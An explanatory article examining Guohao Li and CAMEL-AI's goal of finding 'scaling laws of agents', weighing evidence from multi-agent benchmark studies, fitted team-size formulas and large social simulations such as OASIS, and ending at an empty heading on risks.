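# Guohao Li and the search for scaling laws of AI agents

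## What Li and CAMEL-AI set out to find

Guohao Li is a computer scientist who founded CAMEL-AI, an open-source research community whose stated purpose is "finding the scaling laws of agents". CAMEL-AI uses this phrase to mean learning how AI agents change as their number grows, as they act in more settings, and as they learn from experience. Li earned a doctorate in computer science in 2023 at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. He worked mainly on computer vision and deep learning there, according to KAUST's *Guohao Li*. He was then a postdoctoral researcher with Philip Torr at the University of Oxford. CAMEL-AI lists Torr and Li's doctoral supervisor, Bernard Ghanem, as advisers.

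Li is also founder and chief executive of Eigent AI, a British company that makes multi-agent software. Eigent AI's *Imagining A Society where Artificial Agents & Humans Coexist* dates the company to 2023 and describes it as emerging from CAMEL-AI. Li's GitHub account, lightaime, presents Eigent's desktop program as a free alternative to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and the contact address for CAMEL-AI's code is an Eigent one. Students at the London School of Economics interviewed Li for a podcast, The TalkTank's *Finding the scaling laws of agent*, and its show notes describe the start-up as a way to continue the research. Eigent stands to gain if people believe that more agents do better work, so measurements by outside groups deserve particular weight.

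### Agents, environments and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It becomes an AI agent when it pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. For example, it might run a search, read a page, then decide what to search for next. An agent acts in an environment, such as a computer terminal or a simulated social network, which returns the results of its actions. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share an environment form a multi-agent system.

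The vocabulary of agents is older than language models. In his 2023 slides for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Building AI Society with Agents*, Li quoted Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in which an agent must sense the state of its environment, act on that state and have a goal. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that lead to good results. The reward can come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether the agent did the task correctly.

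### What a scaling law is

In AI, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a measured outcome from the size of some input, also at sizes nobody has yet tried. The standard example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (their count left out the ones that encode vocabulary and word position). The training text came from the web and ran to as many as 23 billion tokens, or word pieces. For each model they measured the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. With enough data and training, the loss followed

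L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. The small exponent makes for modest returns. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 0.84, a cut of about 16%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many. For a model of one billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.38, and for ten billion, a size beyond the range of those experiments, it gives 1.99. Someone deciding whether to pay for the larger model can use that number before training starts.

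The trend held over six orders of magnitude in N and hardly depended on a model's shape. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. They also noted that the formula applied only when neither data nor training was the bottleneck, that its constant depended on how they cut text into tokens, and that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues refined the advice on dividing a budget between model size and data, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts. Scaling laws can evidently be useful without a theory behind them, since it was still unclear in 2025 why loss follows a power law.

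Other sciences use the term "scaling law" more loosely. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) applies it to relations between two quantities in fields from biology to social science, such as how active members of a communication network are and how much their message counts fluctuate. In this sense, a scaling law of agents could describe how they behave without implying that larger groups perform better.

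### How the mission took shape

Li's 2023 slides begin with Marvin Minsky, whose 1986 book *The Society of Mind* argued that intelligence arises from societies of simple processes, each mindless on its own. Turning to language models, Li wrote "Model abilities emerge is the past" and "Agent abilities emerge is the future". On the next slide, he announced a new era of multi-agent systems under the heading "The next scaling laws?" He offered no formula or data for such a law. The groups he showed were small by later standards: his own CAMEL framework, in which agents talk to each other in set roles, and a simulated town of 25 agents.

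A scaling law is useful because it lets researchers predict how large systems will perform from tests on small ones. But such tests give little warning of emergent abilities, which large systems have and small ones lack. CAMEL-AI's later statements kept both scaling laws and emergent abilities as aims and did not say how the two fit together.

By 3 October 2024, CAMEL-AI had a firm answer to the question. In an unsigned post, CAMEL-AI (2024) wrote that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) exists, "it must be a multi-agent system". The post set out a hypothesis with three dimensions (the number of agents, environments and memory) and linked each to work the community had already done. For environments, that work was CRAB, a benchmark that tests agents across several settings. In a later version of the post, CAMEL-AI replaced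 memory with "evolution", meaning that agents improve by interacting with environments, through training or memory.

A second unsigned post, CAMEL-AI's *Scaling Environments for Agents*, restated the mission around the end of March 2025. The date follows from CAMEL-AI's launch-week page, which lists the environments initiative on the first day and a project called Loong on the second, and from CAMEL-AI's *Loong* (2025), which is dated 1 April. The post presents the three axes (number of agents, environments and evolution) as questions. CAMEL-AI asks how agents behave in large numbers and what new abilities arise from their interactions, how to build environments in which agents can learn complex reasoning and long-term decision-making, and how agents can improve through interaction with their environment. Only the question about the number of agents concerns what happens as a quantity grows,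 while the other two are engineering questions about how to build something that works. The post focuses on environments, which CAMEL-AI regards as the data that agent training lacks.

The mission statement that accompanies the code is more modest than the 2024 post. In it, CAMEL-AI says it believes that studying agents on a large scale offers insight into their behaviour, capabilities and potential risks, and advertises software for simulating up to a million of them. That research could succeed even if large groups turned out to be no more capable than small ones, but the claim about AGI depends on large groups being more capable.

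### Five reasons for using many agents

The October 2024 post gave five reasons for working on multi-agent systems. Some imply that adding agents should improve results under conditions that an experiment can check. Others are reasons to model several agents, but leave open whether adding more would help.

CAMEL-AI put diversity first, arguing, as Minsky had, that intelligence comes from the interplay of different perspectives and capabilities. This implies that a new member should help a group to the extent that its errors differ from everyone else's. Such gains can run out quickly. If N estimates are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8, and adding more can never raise the figure above 5.

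Copies of one language model have the same training, so they are likely to share many mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), whose title refers to the old finding that people pull less hard on a rope as the team grows, proposes a two-parameter formula for estimating how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. The parameters come from a small pilot run. When β, one of the parameters, is close to zero, the number of independent contributors has a hard ceiling, and when β is positive, further agents still add something. Diversity is therefore a reason to add agents only while the new ones differ from the old. Minsky's picture may also not carry over well to language models. His agents were simple parts of one mind, whereas a single language model can already translate, write code and plan, so it may already contain the diversity he had in mind.

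The second reason, "divide and conquer", predicts that adding agents will help when a problem splits into independent parts. The gains should stop once every part has an agent. Much of the benefit may be saved time, since one agent can often work through the same parts in sequence. Coordination overhead, the computation and information lost when agents communicate, works against these gains. If every agent can message every other, ten agents have 45 channels and a hundred have 4,950. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey that Li cited in his slides, already listed heavier computation and harder communication as drawbacks of larger groups, alongside the benefit of dividing work.

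CAMEL-AI also argues for improvement on the basis of inference, the running of a trained model, because a multi-agent system offers a structured way to spend more computing power on a problem by distributing the work or the search. But the improvement might come from the extra computation rather than from the agents. Ten agents making one attempt each use about ten times the computation of one agent making one attempt, and a single agent allowed ten attempts might do just as well. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing one agent with many agents on the same total computing budget.

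The comparison with human society is a weaker basis for prediction. CAMEL-AI suggested that copying society's structure would bring in useful inductive biases, or built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others. Groups of people have done things that no individual could. Hu, Yin and colleagues made the same comparison, using space exploration as an example, in *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, the description of a July 2025 workshop that Torr co-organised. They left open whether the principle of scaling could "also apply to the growth in the number of agents". People bring different knowledge to a group, and each can do only so much in a day, but a thousand agents running on one model all have roughly the same knowledge. The analogy is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't provide a rate of improvement or a reason to expect one that holds across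 tasks.

Imperfect information is a reason to model several agents, but it gives little reason to add more. In a negotiation, each side knows things the other does not, so a faithful simulation of two firms bargaining needs two agents with separate knowledge, and using twenty would not make it more faithful. If the aim is to solve a problem rather than simulate the parties to it, pooling the information in one place, where possible, may work better than dividing it among agents.

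### From a hypothesized graph to a law

CAMEL-AI illustrated its hypothesis with a three-dimensional surface plot titled "The Scaling Law of Agents". The horizontal axes are the number of agents and the environment, and the vertical axis is evolution. Coloured, overlapping waves represent levels of intelligence from low to high. The plot has no units, data points or formula. It also does not match the text beside it, which lists evolution as one of three things to scale up, whereas in the plot evolution results from the other two.

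CAMEL-AI placed the plot under a heading that calls it a hypothesis, but the idea has not always been presented as one since. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a 2025 survey, states that agent systems "display scaling regularities along three axes", citing only CAMEL-AI's 2025 post, which posed the axes as questions and reported no measurements.

Kaplan and colleagues also described a surface, with loss as the height above model size N and amount of data D, and they gave its equation:

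L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(a/b) + D_c / D]^b

Here a and b are the exponents for model size and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. If the model grows but the data stay the same, returns diminish. A model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid this penalty. With a similar equation for agents, a developer could calculate how many more environments to build before it made sense to run ten times as many agents.

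A scaling law for agents would first require axes that people can measure. Agents are easy to count, but the count may not mean much. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out that some studies report that ten agents helped and others that ten did not, and that the field has no shared unit, comparable to parameters or tokens, for reconciling them. Existing scaling laws do not provide one. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the number of agents as a separate axis from the number of parameters, because adding agents changes the pattern of interactions even when the model and prompt stay fixed. Environments are harder to measure, since "more" could mean more settings, more varied settings, harder tasks or longer ones. Evolution covers both training, which changes a model's parameters, and memory, which changes only what the model reads, so the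 two would need separate units.

The outcome must also be defined. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) separates research that adds agents to improve performance from research that adds them to study emergent social behaviour, and a single curve cannot describe both. The usual measure of performance is the share of tasks solved, either in one attempt (pass@1) or in at least one of five (pass@5). These shares cannot exceed 100%, so any curve through them must eventually bend, at a point that depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. In a social simulation, the outcome might be how far opinions in a group converge, and a higher number is not an improvement.

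Once researchers had chosen the axes and an outcome to measure, they could fit a formula, provided they accounted for computation. A thousand agents use roughly a thousand times the computation of one, and a larger set of environments often comes with more training. Unless the systems being compared use the same amount of computation, a rising curve might show only that extra computation helps, which is already well known.

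Prediction is the hardest requirement. Researchers would have to fit the formula to small groups of agents, record its prediction for a much larger group, and only then run that group. The prediction has to come first because nearly any smooth curve can be fitted closely to four or five existing points. The formula would also have to hold when the agents are organised differently. For language models, width and depth turned out to matter little once the number of parameters was fixed. The counterpart for agents is the arrangement of the group: who talks to whom, what role each agent has and which model runs them. If each arrangement needs its own exponent, a developer cannot apply a formula fitted to one system to a different one.

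## Does adding agents improve performance on tasks?

Guohao Li's work on this question began with two agents. In the CAMEL framework, which he and his co-authors published in 2023, a person supplies a task idea and two roles, such as a stock trader and a programmer. One agent plays the user and gives instructions one at a time, and the other plays the assistant and carries them out. The opening prompts keep each agent in its role, a technique called "inception prompting", so the two can continue without human help. Li and his co-authors compared the pair's solutions with answers a single model wrote in one go. Human judges and GPT-4 both preferred the pair's solutions in most cases.

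That result doesn't show that the second agent mattered. The pair worked through many turns and so used far more computation than the single model, which had no chance to revise its answer. Even with equal computation, comparing two agents with one gives only two data points, too few to establish how performance scales with the number of agents.

### More than a thousand agents

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, went much further. Its system, MacNet, arranges agents in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loop back. Each node has a worker agent, and each link has a critic. When a worker finishes a draft, the critic on the outgoing link suggests improvements, and the next worker revises the draft and passes on only the revised version, without the conversation behind it.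 In a fully connected network, the text the last agent has to read therefore grows in proportion to the number of workers rather than the square of that number.

MacNet ran with more than a thousand agents, but that count includes the critics, one for each link between workers. A fully connected network of 45 workers has 990 links, and so 1,035 agents.

As the networks grew, performance followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The general form is

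Q(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the size of the team on whatever scale the researcher chooses, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. If performance follows this curve, there is a team size beyond which more agents add almost nothing.

The tests used GPT-3.5 on general-knowledge questions, short programs, software projects and sentence writing. With about four workers, the best layout (a random network) averaged 0.65 across the four benchmarks, against 0.58 for a single model reasoning step by step. But on the short programs, the single model scored 0.61 and all six team layouts scored lower, between 0.37 and 0.55. The differences between layouts were often larger than the average gain from using a team. The teams also revised their work over several rounds, which the single model did not do, so the extra computation could account for the gain.

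### One agent against a team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of computation. Working at Google and MIT, they ran 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents: a single agent; independent agents whose outputs are simply joined; a centralised team under an orchestrator; a decentralised team that debates; and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. Every system had the same tools and prompts, and a budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

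The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
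| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change in performance was −0.3%. The structure of the task explains much of the variation. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and then crafting, in that order. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and then used much of its budget on messages.

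The budgets may not have been equal. Centralised teams solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents but had about a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Using more tokens would favour the teams, which makes the lack of an average gain more striking.

Kim and colleagues infer from their results that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This rule of thumb held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But on WorkBench, the debating teams gained slightly even though single agents already solved 62.9% of tasks. The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. In the regression, the rule corresponds to an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. Its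 p-value is 0.004 if the 260 runs count as independent, but 0.105 after correcting for their coming from only six benchmarks. The single-agent score by itself remains significant after the correction, but mostly because systems score higher on easier tasks.

The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the runs. The difference in wrong answers was much smaller. Independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams solved 46.3%, about the same as single agents.

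Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict performance. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit (R² = 0.373). A version with four parameters, based on the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little. The full formula did better at ranking arrangements, correctly predicting the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing.

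The formula was less accurate for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would score highest, at 56%. They actually scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team beat them with each model.

Despite its title, the study mostly varied how agents were arranged rather than how many there were. Teams in the main runs had three agents, plus an orchestrator in some arrangements. The estimated effect of the number of agents on its own was indistinguishable from zero. In a smaller test with one, three, five, seven and nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five.

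The clearest regularity in the data is about cost. The number of reasoning turns T grew with the number of agents n as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, though six and ten are extrapolations. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. With 4,800 tokens to spend, that leaves it 667 tokens per turn, while a team taking 157 turns would have 31. This is coordination overhead in its plainest form: on a fixed budget, a large enough team has no room left to think.

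### Performance that rises and then falls

If overhead grows faster than the benefit of another agent, performance should peak at some team size and then decline. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Jialing Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a peak in teams of one to eight agents that all ran on the same model. The agents had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer. Performance fell as teams grew when the models had seven or eight billion parameters, but tended to rise and then fall when they had about 70 billion.

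A longer conversation is harder for a model to use, so length alone might have caused the decline. Jialing Li and colleagues tested this by adding neutral filler so that every team read the same amount of text. The inverted U remained; on abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. They attribute the decline to coordination overhead.

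The samples were very small. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, and correct answers fell from 37 out of 51 with four agents to 33 with eight, a drop that chance could easily produce. The Gemini tests strengthen the evidence for a peak, but the peak is in a different place in each study, and neither study provides a way to calculate it for a new model or task.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers larger teams of 10 to 80 agents. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the final code. The drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose agents often proposed conflicting changes. With 80 agents, the Sonnet team proposed 876 changes and the Opus team proposed 980, and both completed few of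 them.

Newer models completed most of their changes even in large teams. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. How much coordination hinders a team therefore depends on the model, and a curve fitted to one generation of models might not hold for the next. However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger teams do better work, because the games were poor throughout.

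### Formulas for the number of agents

Two papers from 2026 fit curves to team size directly. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* models how many of a team's N agents contribute independent answers:

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

This is the formula for averaging correlated estimates, with the correlation r replaced by cN^(−β) so that the correlation between agents' answers can fall as the team grows. The parameter c sets the initial correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls.

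The experiments used teams of up to 30 agents, which answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, agents saw each other's answers. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B on maths word problems, debate gave c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. Ten agents are then worth

10 / (1 + 0.57 × 9 × 10^(−0.014)) = 1.7

independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.9. Self-correction gave c = 0.34 and β = 0.252, which makes ten agents worth 3.7 and a hundred worth 8.7. The values for a hundred agents go well beyond the data.

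With parameters fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, the formula predicted the results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. A logistic curve, the shape MacNet's results followed, had an error of 73.4% in the same test. On two other model families, the formula's errors were 11.9% and 5.8%.

It predicts how varied the answers are, though, not how accurate they are. Ten agents that give ten different wrong numbers count as ten independent contributors. In the maths experiment, self-correction raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points from a base of about 10%, and debate raised it by 16.4, even though debating agents gave much less varied answers. Agents did about as well without seeing each other's work, so most of the gain seems to come from taking a second look at the problem.

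Mixing models from three families lowered c from 0.57 to 0.35 on the same problems, which raises the ceiling from about 1.8 independent agents to 2.9. This supports CAMEL-AI's argument for diversity, but the effect on accuracy is again less certain. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams mixing stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher.

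The second formula does predict performance. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a system from Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. Up to eight subagents, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), write and test solutions. A central program keeps the results in a shared database and hands promising solutions back to the subagents to improve or combine. The outcome is the percentile the system would have reached on the human leaderboard, averaged over 30 competitions. For N subagents working for t hours, the formula is

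P(N, t) = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854 (this β is unrelated to the one in the previous formula). With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives the 57th percentile for one subagent after 24 hours and the 74th for eight. The measured values were 56.8 and 71.8. Across teams of one, two, four and eight, the fit had an R² of 0.98.

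Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested the formula on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept β, refitted the other two parameters using only the results for one and two subagents, and predicted the results for eight with a typical error of 3.6 percentile points. Of all the work on team size, this comes closest to what Kaplan and colleagues did for language models, because a developer could use the formula to decide how many subagents to run. For a budget of C GPU-hours, the best number is about √(γC/β), which gives nine subagents for 144 GPU-hours. Doubling the budget increases the best number about 1.4 times.

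However, the range is narrow, and the evidence is weakest at the top of it. After 72 hours, four subagents had reached 76.5 and eight had reached 76.0, while the formula gives 74 and 78. The measurements are too noisy to show whether the gains had stopped. The formula could not have revealed a peak either, because its designers required it to rise towards 100 as the number of subagents grows. It gives about 86 for a hundred subagents over 72 hours, but nobody has tested this.

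With equal computation of 144 GPU-hours, eight subagents scored 7.5 points higher than one. This gain depended on sharing results. When eight subagents worked separately and the best solution was chosen at the end, the score levelled off at about that of a single subagent. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the subagents with single calls to the language model but kept the shared search, the system still reached 73.7 after 72 hours. Much of the benefit therefore comes from searching in parallel, guided by a reliable score. The subagents communicate only through the database, so they avoid most of the overhead that Kim and colleagues measured. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that the advantage of adding subagents is specific to their design.

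### Large teams that succeeded in 2026

Some much larger teams have achieved results that benchmark scores don't capture. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Google (2026) credits teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash with solving seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for $20,000. These results show that large teams can work despite coordination overhead. But success at one team size doesn't show how well a team a tenth as large would have done with the same budget.

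The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives a better idea of what such teams need. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, let agents choose what to prove next and made finished results easy to find. Anthropic's account lets readers compare two ways of organising the work, but it includes no results for smaller or larger teams.

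Anthropic compared a coordinated team with independent agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The team's 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. However, the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside that code. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The team also found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, so the independent agents found only nine that the team had missed.

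## What simulations of large agent societies show

CAMEL-AI's question about the number of agents also covers how they behave in large groups, whether or not they get better at anything. Its main evidence comes from OASIS, a simulator of X or Reddit populated by language-model agents. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports runs with up to a million agents. Li is one of the paper's three corresponding authors, and Ghanem and Torr are co-authors.

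### How OASIS works

The environment server is a database that stands in for the platform. It stores the users, their posts and comments, who follows whom, and a log of every action. Each agent starts with a profile, drawn from a real account or written by a language model.

Simulated time usually moves in steps of three minutes. Every agent has 24 activity probabilities, one for each hour of the day, and at each step the time engine activates the agent with the probability for the current hour. For agents modelled on real accounts, each probability reflects how often the account's owner posted at that hour.

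The recommendation system then decides what an active agent can read. In the version modelled on X, agents see popular posts from accounts they follow, along with posts from strangers, which the system ranks by

score = R × F × S

where R falls as the post ages and S measures how similar the post is to the agent's profile and recent posts. F is the larger of 1 and log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1), so an author needs about a million followers to double a post's score. The Reddit version ranks posts by

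h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

where u and d are upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed starting date. A post with ten times the net upvotes of another ranks level with it if the other is 12.5 hours newer.

The agent module extends Li's CAMEL framework. It gives the language model the recommended posts, their likes and comments, and the agent's past actions. The model writes a reason and chooses from up to 21 actions, such as posting, following, disliking or doing nothing. The server records the result, which changes what other agents see later.

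Most of the computing goes into running the language model. OASIS therefore runs the agents, the server and the model as separate processes that exchange queued messages, so no agent has to wait for another's answer. A manager program spreads the requests evenly across GPUs.

### How closely the agents resemble people

Yang and colleagues used OASIS to recreate 198 real cases of a post spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The agents ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Over the first 150 minutes of each case, the typical error was about 30% of the real final value. The simulations did not consistently overestimate or underestimate how many users spread a post, but their chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suggest that OASIS captures popular accounts broadcasting to their followers better than intermediaries passing a post along. If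 large societies differ from small ones because influence travels through long chains, OASIS will tend to miss the difference.

The agents also follow the crowd more than people do. Yang and colleagues repeated a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, using 3,600 agents and 116,932 real Reddit comments. Each comment began with one like, one dislike or neither. Comments that began with a like ended with scores close to those in the human experiment. When a comment began with a dislike, people tended to push its score back up, while agents added further dislikes or gave fewer likes.

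These are the only two tests against human data, and the larger has 3,600 agents. *Project OASIS*, CAMEL-AI's post about the simulator, calls agent simulations "not mature enough to be useful in real-world systems". It also advertises Matrix, a product built with OASIS and hosted by Eigent, as a way for marketers to try out captions and product managers to gather feedback.

### Tests at three sizes

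To test the effect of society size, Yang and colleagues put the same 196 agents, based on real users with large followings, into societies of 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents. The agents discussed whether Helen, a successful author of westerns, should risk her time on a more ambitious novel. After 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the advice that the 196 gave in each society. It rated their advice more helpful with each increase in size. A visual map of the answers also showed more variety in the larger societies.

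Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that simulating group behaviour accurately takes many agents. But the judge rated helpfulness rather than accuracy, and the study had no human answers for comparison. The judge's criteria also included completeness and depth, which favour fuller answers. Yang and colleagues explain the improvement by the more varied posts that the 196 agents encountered in a larger society. If that is right, showing 196 agents the same posts without the other 100,000 agents might work equally well, but nobody has run that comparison.

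The second test used false statements, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta", and societies of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Each post again began with a like, a dislike or neither. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the agents disagreed with the posts in their comments. With 100 agents, the initial vote made no visible difference. With 10,000 agents, they disagreed clearly more with posts that began with a dislike, while an initial like had no such effect.

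However, the number of posts grew along with the number of agents, from 219 to 21,919. The recommendation system kept 50 posts available for 100 agents and 5,000 for 10,000. A tenth of the agents woke at each step and read five posts each, so an available post had, on average,

(100 × 0.1 × 5) / 50 = (10,000 × 0.1 × 5) / 5,000 = 1

reader per step in both societies. The crowd around any one post was therefore no bigger in the larger society. What did grow was the sample. The smallest society produced about 14 comments per step, or roughly five for each starting vote, and the largest produced 1,393. A hundred times as many comments makes the margin of error about ten times smaller, so the herd effect could have been present all along and simply too small to detect among 100 agents.

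### The million-agent run

Yang and colleagues' largest simulation combined 196 core users with a million ordinary agents. The core users posted four news stories and a false version of each. The run covered 60 steps, or three hours of simulated time at the usual rate, and took less than a week on 24 Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs. For all four stories, more of the agents' posts resembled the false version than the true one.

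Most of the million agents took no part. An ordinary agent had a 0.01 chance of being activated at each of the 60 steps, so it averaged 0.6 turns and had about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of never being activated. Only about 12% of the agents would have had the two or more turns needed to post something and later respond to a reaction.

The reported total of 733,824 posts looks too high for the activation rates, which imply about 601,000 turns, including some 1,200 by core users. Chance would change that number by only a thousand or so. Posts alone outnumber turns by 22%, even though agents could also use a turn to like, comment or follow. The most likely explanation is that agents took several actions in one turn, which their prompt, given in the appendix, allows. The total may also include reposts. Extra posts by active agents would not change the number of agents that were never activated.

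The result on misinformation is also hard to interpret. All four false stories ended in hashtags and none of the true ones did. The false ones also made more dramatic claims, such as that exercise would be "deemed unnecessary in five years", so the agents may have been responding to the style. Yang and colleagues report no smaller run with the same stories, so the experiment shows that OASIS can handle a million accounts but not that a million agents behave differently from a thousand. They did not fit a formula to any of their results, and three sizes would have been too few to test one.

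### Where group size changes the outcome

Simpler simulations give clearer evidence about the effects of group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its recent rounds, and nearly every group ends up agreeing on one word. To simulate large populations, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word in every possible memory state, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. In checks, the results closely matched those from live agents.

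In small groups, early luck often decided which word won. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until above some threshold it won every time. That word was not always the one individual agents preferred. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", so a developer who had tested only one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong winner for larger groups.

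Flint and colleagues explain the large-group results with an equation for an infinite population:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The equation does not include the number of agents. Above a threshold number of agents, simulations match the equation's predictions, and adding more agents does not change which word wins. This regularity was tested over several orders of magnitude in the number of agents. But the threshold ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another, so measuring it for one combination gives little guidance about the next.

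A second group found a formula that fits many models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one agent what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. Its probability of choosing the first was

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m is the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent facing a 75–25 split would join the majority 88% of the time. The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, with different values of β and h for each.

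From β and h, De Marzo and colleagues could predict when a group would stay stuck on an opinion its members would not otherwise favour. In one experiment, 35 agents with fixed views joined a group of 50 and turned it against its usual opinion, and the group did not turn back after the 35 left. Experiments have confirmed predictions from the formula, but it only describes how an agent responds to the current balance of opinion in a group, not how behaviour changes as the group grows.

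### Risks in groups of working agents

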